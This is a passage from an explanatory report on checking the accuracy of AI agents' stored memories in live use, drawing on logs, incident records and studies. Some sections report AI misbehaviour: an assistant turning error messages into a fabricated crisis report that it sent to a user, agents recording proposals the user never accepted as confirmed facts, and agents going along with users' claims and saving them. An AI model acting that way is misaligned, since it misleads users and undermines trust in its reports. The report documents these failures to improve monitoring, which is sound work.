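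At Wang's rates for Mem0, building stores for 300 users would cost at least $150 and take about 600 hours of machine time. Building them three times with each of two models would cost at least $900 and take about 3,600 hours. Answering and marking would cost extra, and Spencer's original study used more model calls for marking (15,000) than for answering (12,700). Human checks of the answer key and the judge would probably be the hardest cost to reduce.

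A small team could start by planting facts, inspecting the records where errors would do the most harm, and counting wrong answers separately from abstentions. With 300 users, this would be enough to detect an allergy error that affects one user in 100. The team could add repeated runs and model changes before each major release.

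## Checking memory in live use

Developers with real users don't know the right answers in advance, as testers with simulated users do. The users' conversations are the closest thing to an answer key, but they are private. The memory software and the models also keep changing while people use them. Users correct some errors, but only those they notice. Someone with a peanut allergy will complain if an agent orders them peanuts, but if the agent wrongly records the allergy for their flatmate too and leaves peanuts out of every meal, the flatmate may never find out.

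### Two months of logs from one project

From January 2026, Helwig used the coding agent Claude Code on one research project of about 633,000 lines of code. The agent's memory runs on hooks, small programs that start automatically at set moments, such as when a session begins or the user sends a message. Between 2 July and 30 August, Helwig's software logged 78,933 hook runs. Of these, 85 failed (about one in 930), 84 of them in the first three weeks.

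Twenty failures occurred on the first day, when the software could not handle some characters in real transcripts. Another 34 came from database faults, 17 from the programs that save each session, and 14 from stray control characters in the text. Helwig fixed the causes of all but four, which stopped for no known reason.

Every hook logs a heartbeat, a row in a database, before it does its main work, so a crash leaves a failure row and a hook that has stopped running leaves a gap. At the start of each session, eleven health checks look for such gaps and for other faults, such as unprocessed recent text, stored passages without vectors, a damaged index or files, or an embedding model that doesn't respond. If all is well, the user sees one line with the result "11/11 GREEN". Otherwise the line shows the fault and a suggested repair.

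Helwig reports that none of the 85 failures was silent. This is nearly true by definition, because a failure that left no trace would not have been counted. Helwig also lists known gaps. A hook can crash before it writes its row, the heartbeat database can fail, and a mid-session fault goes unflagged until the next check.

Three incidents came to light during ten days in August when Helwig also recorded how long each step took and what the memory showed the agent:

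- One hook took 11.3 seconds, against a limit of 3 seconds, partly because it first tried a network address where nothing was listening. The software's 580 offline tests could not have caught this.
- The backup embedding model produced vectors of 768 numbers, but the index needed 1,024, so the backup could never have worked. The delay it caused meant that the agent lost the memories retrieved for at least one message.
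- Two of the three reminders that the memory issued in normal use went to automatic messages, which nobody was reading.

The heartbeat log recorded no failures in those ten days. The hooks ran, but they were slow or did something useless, and Helwig found this out only from the additional measurements.

The record covers one project with one human operator and includes no comparable period without the system, so it can't show that the checks made the agent more reliable. Helwig built the system and judged which reminders were relevant. The agent that uses the memory also helped build it, runs its routine maintenance and helped draft the paper. Helwig has published a plan to switch off parts of the system for 14 days at a time, which would be a better test.

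### When every check passes and the memory is wrong

A health check shows that memory is running, whereas a content check compares what it holds with what people said or with the world. Suppose a user tells a personal assistant, "I'm allergic to peanuts and my flatmate is allergic to shellfish," and the system stores the two allergies the wrong way round. Health checks like Helwig's would give these results:

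| Health check | Result for the swapped allergies |
|---|---|
| Has the software processed recent text? | Yes, it processed the conversation that evening |
| Did every hook run? | Yes, including the one that wrote the false record |
| Does each record have a vector of the right length? | Yes, a false sentence converts as easily as a true one |
| Are the index and files intact? | Yes, the false record is exactly as the system wrote it |
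| Does the embedding model respond? | Yes, and a search for "allergy" finds the false record |

The assistant then orders satay for the user while every light is green.

This kind of failure also happens in practice. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes eight weeks with a personal assistant that has about 40 scheduled jobs and a store of more than 1,100 notes. In one incident, the software saved error messages where another job expected findings from the notes. The model turned them into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. The assistant sent this analysis to the user as a routine report, and no test or alarm caught the error.

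Wu documented 22 silent incidents, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of them, although the system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks. For months, 67 of those checks had run empty commands and passed every time. Wu found them when a deliberately introduced fault did not set off a new check, and now tests every new check by introducing a fault. Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, but that the checks added afterwards would block a repeat of 13.

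Wu's record also covers one system, described by the people who run it, and many of the incidents had nothing to do with memory. It includes only failures that someone eventually found. It does not contradict Helwig's report of no silent failures, because Wu counted only silent incidents and Helwig counted only logged incidents.

A memory system that runs normally can still store a lot of false information. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) replayed conversations to two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, and then inspected what they had stored. When the agents stored a proposal that the user never accepted, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86–100% of cases. For example, "Shall we book the Friday flight?" could become "The user is flying on Friday", which a health check would count as a successful write.

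### Planted facts

A developer can plant facts in a live service, as laboratory tests do, by creating test accounts. A script gives each account's assistant some facts, changes a few, and tests its recall every week and after every update. Because the accounts belong to no real user, this raises no privacy problem and puts no false facts into the assistant's memory of a real user.

The script should include changes that require the system to rework conclusions it has stored. *MemShift* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that has stored "my important contacts are Ana, Ben, and Chloé", a list it derived from the user's records. If the user redefines "important", the assistant may miss the change, or detect it but draw up a wrong new list. Both failures produce a wrong final answer, but they need different repairs. The list can also go wrong when a new model takes over writing the memories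 or when the user exports them to another product.

Test accounts miss errors that depend on how real people use the service, because a script is unlikely to include a joke, a shared account or a forwarded email from a relative with the same first name. Even if the service gets every fact right in a test account, it may still have a particular user's facts wrong.

### Comparison with the original transcripts

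To find errors in real users' stored memories, a developer can draw a random sample of records and compare each with the conversation it came from. As in laboratory tests, about 300 records give a 95% chance of finding at least one error if 1% of records are wrong. This comparison would catch the swapped allergies but not an allergy that the system never stored, because there is no record to draw. To find omissions, the developer also has to sample conversations and check whether the important facts in them were stored.

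The comparison is possible only while the transcripts still exist. Even then, it misses changes the user never mentioned and cases where the agent fails to retrieve or use a correct record.

### Sources and version histories

A live product can also check a memory just before using it. GitHub (2026) describes such a design in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*. When its coding agent saves a fact about a project, it also saves references to the lines of code that support it. Before using the fact, the agent rereads those lines in the current version of the code. If they contradict the memory, the agent is supposed to store a corrected one.

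GitHub planted false memories that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code. It reports that its agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the memories, but doesn't give the number of cases. These errors were fairly easy to find because the citations themselves were bad. A false memory can also cite real code that seems to support it. In GitHub's own example, the memory is that the version number must match in three files, and it cites a line in each. Those lines show that the numbers match today, but not that they have to.

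Checking references also misses information that arrives later. *MemShift* found that a check based on the writing model's citations detected every change of definition but missed records that came to belong to an item afterwards. For example, if a list of important contacts cites records for Ana, Ben and Chloé, and David becomes an important contact in June, none of the cited records will change, so the check will not detect that he is missing.

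This method works better for code than for personal facts, because the agent can read the current code, while an old transcript shows only what the user said at the time.

According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory in Claude Managed Agents creates a version that later edits cannot alter and that remains even if someone deletes the memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that developers can see which agent and session a memory came from. To undo a change, a developer finds the earlier version and writes its text back. The Dreaming feature puts its results in a separate store and leaves the original unchanged, so a developer can compare the two before switching to the new one.

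This is a good way to investigate an error that someone already suspects, but it doesn't reveal the error by itself. The history of the swapped allergies would still show the right agent, session and time.

The version history may also be too short to trace an old error. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days and recent ones for longer. A file that changes once a year may therefore keep its history, but if an agent rewrites a file every night, the version from before a March error could be gone by September. Developers can export versions to keep them longer.

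### Asking before acting

An agent can also ask the user to confirm the facts behind an action that would be hard to undo. Before it orders dinner, it might write, "I have you down as allergic to shellfish and your flatmate as allergic to peanuts. Is that right?" Most people would spot a mistake at once. *MemTX* (2026) builds a similar check into the memory software, which holds back irreversible actions, such as refunds, bookings and emails, until the memory behind them is confirmed. If a memory later turns out to be wrong, the software repairs what depended on it.

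Confirmation works only for memories that the agent has retrieved, so the agent cannot ask about the peanut allergy if it has lost the record of it. Frequent questions also encourage people to answer yes without reading. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a small interview study with users of AI companions, no participant explicitly objected to being asked before the AI used a memory. According to the paper, this does not show that they would want a question every time.

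### What users can check

ChatGPT users can correct the memory summary or tell ChatGPT not to mention something again. According to OpenAI, the second option makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but does not delete its source. To remove a saved memory completely, a user has to delete it, the chat where it first came up, and any copies in places such as files and connected apps. The summary leaves out some details, so reading all of it is only a partial check of what ChatGPT remembers.

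Correcting an agent does not always remove the error from its memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that go along with what a user claims and save it in their notes. Two messages asking the agent to edit its notes cut later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% with one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% with another. About three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards. Editing the notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation, so a user who takes back a claim should also check the stored entry.

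People also forget what they said. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to remember which parts they had done alone. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than when the participant had done both. Someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would then be right about 31% of the time. Participants also overestimated their accuracy.

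The study did not test memory for personal facts, and people rarely forget that they have a peanut allergy. Its findings matter more for plans and decisions that a user and an agent worked out together. If the agent proposed a Friday flight and later recorded it as the user's choice, the user may read the entry and accept it.

### Research on repairing memory

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It records which operations each work deals with, so one work can count under several operations.

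| Operation | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving information | 269 | 62% |
| Writing it | 200 | 46% |
| Updating it | 127 | 29% |
| Auditing how the agent used it | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting it | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back errors and their effects | 27 | 6% |

None of the 435 works reports how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it takes. Ding and colleagues describe their counts as estimates of a selected body of work, not a census. However, most of their searches deliberately looked for research on control and repair, so the gap is unlikely to be the result of searches that neglected those subjects. The share of works that cover auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% to 46% between 2023 and 2026, though the share that cover rollback stayed below 10%.

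The 27 works on rollback also cover problems that vary widely in difficulty. Restoring an old record is simple if the system kept it. Reversing a half-finished task is harder, and some effects outside the system are permanent. A developer can correct the allergy record in seconds but can't take back the satay already sent out. Developers can find out which orders relied on the false record only if the system logged the memories behind each action at the time. Ding and colleagues propose a test, still at the pilot stage, that scores how well a system changes and repairs its records instead of how well it answers questions.

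### Published error rates from real use

A search found no published error rate for memory in live use. It covered memory documentation and announcements from OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, and included one general web search and one search of the preprint server arXiv. It did not cover Google, Microsoft, Meta or the newest system cards (the safety reports that companies publish with their models), so such a figure may exist.

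The closest available figures do not show how often memory leads to wrong answers in live use. OpenAI's scores for dreaming come from constructed prompts. GitHub tested memory with real developers, who accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without it. They rated 77% of its code-review comments positively with memory and 75% without. This is good evidence that the memory was useful overall, but developers could accept a change that relied on a false memory, or reject one for reasons unrelated to memory. The outside studies of ChatGPT's memory entries did not measure how often the entries led to wrong answers.

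OpenAI has published error rates from live use for facts about the world. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the share of incorrect claims as 4.5% for GPT-5's thinking model and 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. A similar chart for memory would need a different source of correct answers. A checker can look up a country's population on the web, but it needs a user's conversations to check whether an agent has remembered that user's allergy correctly.

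### Privacy, cost and too many alerts

Privacy is a serious obstacle for outside researchers and for any check in which people read the conversations. It is a weaker reason for a company to avoid automated comparisons, because processes such as dreaming already read past chats to write the memories. The company would still need people to check a sample of the automated results, perhaps from users who volunteered.

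Once a user deletes a transcript, it can't be used to correct a false memory, but keeping it for that purpose would defeat the deletion. Claude Managed Agents partly addresses this in its version history by letting a developer erase the text of an old version while keeping the record of who changed it and when.

Cost matters most when a company wants to check every memory. GitHub considered a separate process to clean up stored memories but rejected it as too complex and expensive at its scale. In GitHub's tests, rereading a few lines of code when an agent needed them added no significant delay. Comparing a few hundred records a month with their transcripts would cost little for a company with millions of users.

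When most records are right, even a fairly accurate checker can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 1% of records are wrong, and a checker flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 records, it would flag nine that are wrong and about 50 that are right, so roughly five alerts in six would be false. People soon stop reading such alerts. In Helwig's project, a warning about outdated claims used to appear on about four in five of the messages that asked the agent to build, investigate or decide something. It was so rarely useful that readers skimmed past it. Helwig then restricted reminders to messages that shared rare words with a stored record. In the ten days of detailed measurement, only three of the 14 messages that asked for this kind of work triggered a reminder.

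Wu sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the assistant's output as an ordinary user would, with no programming allowed. Wu continued to find more faults in these sessions than the automated checks caught.
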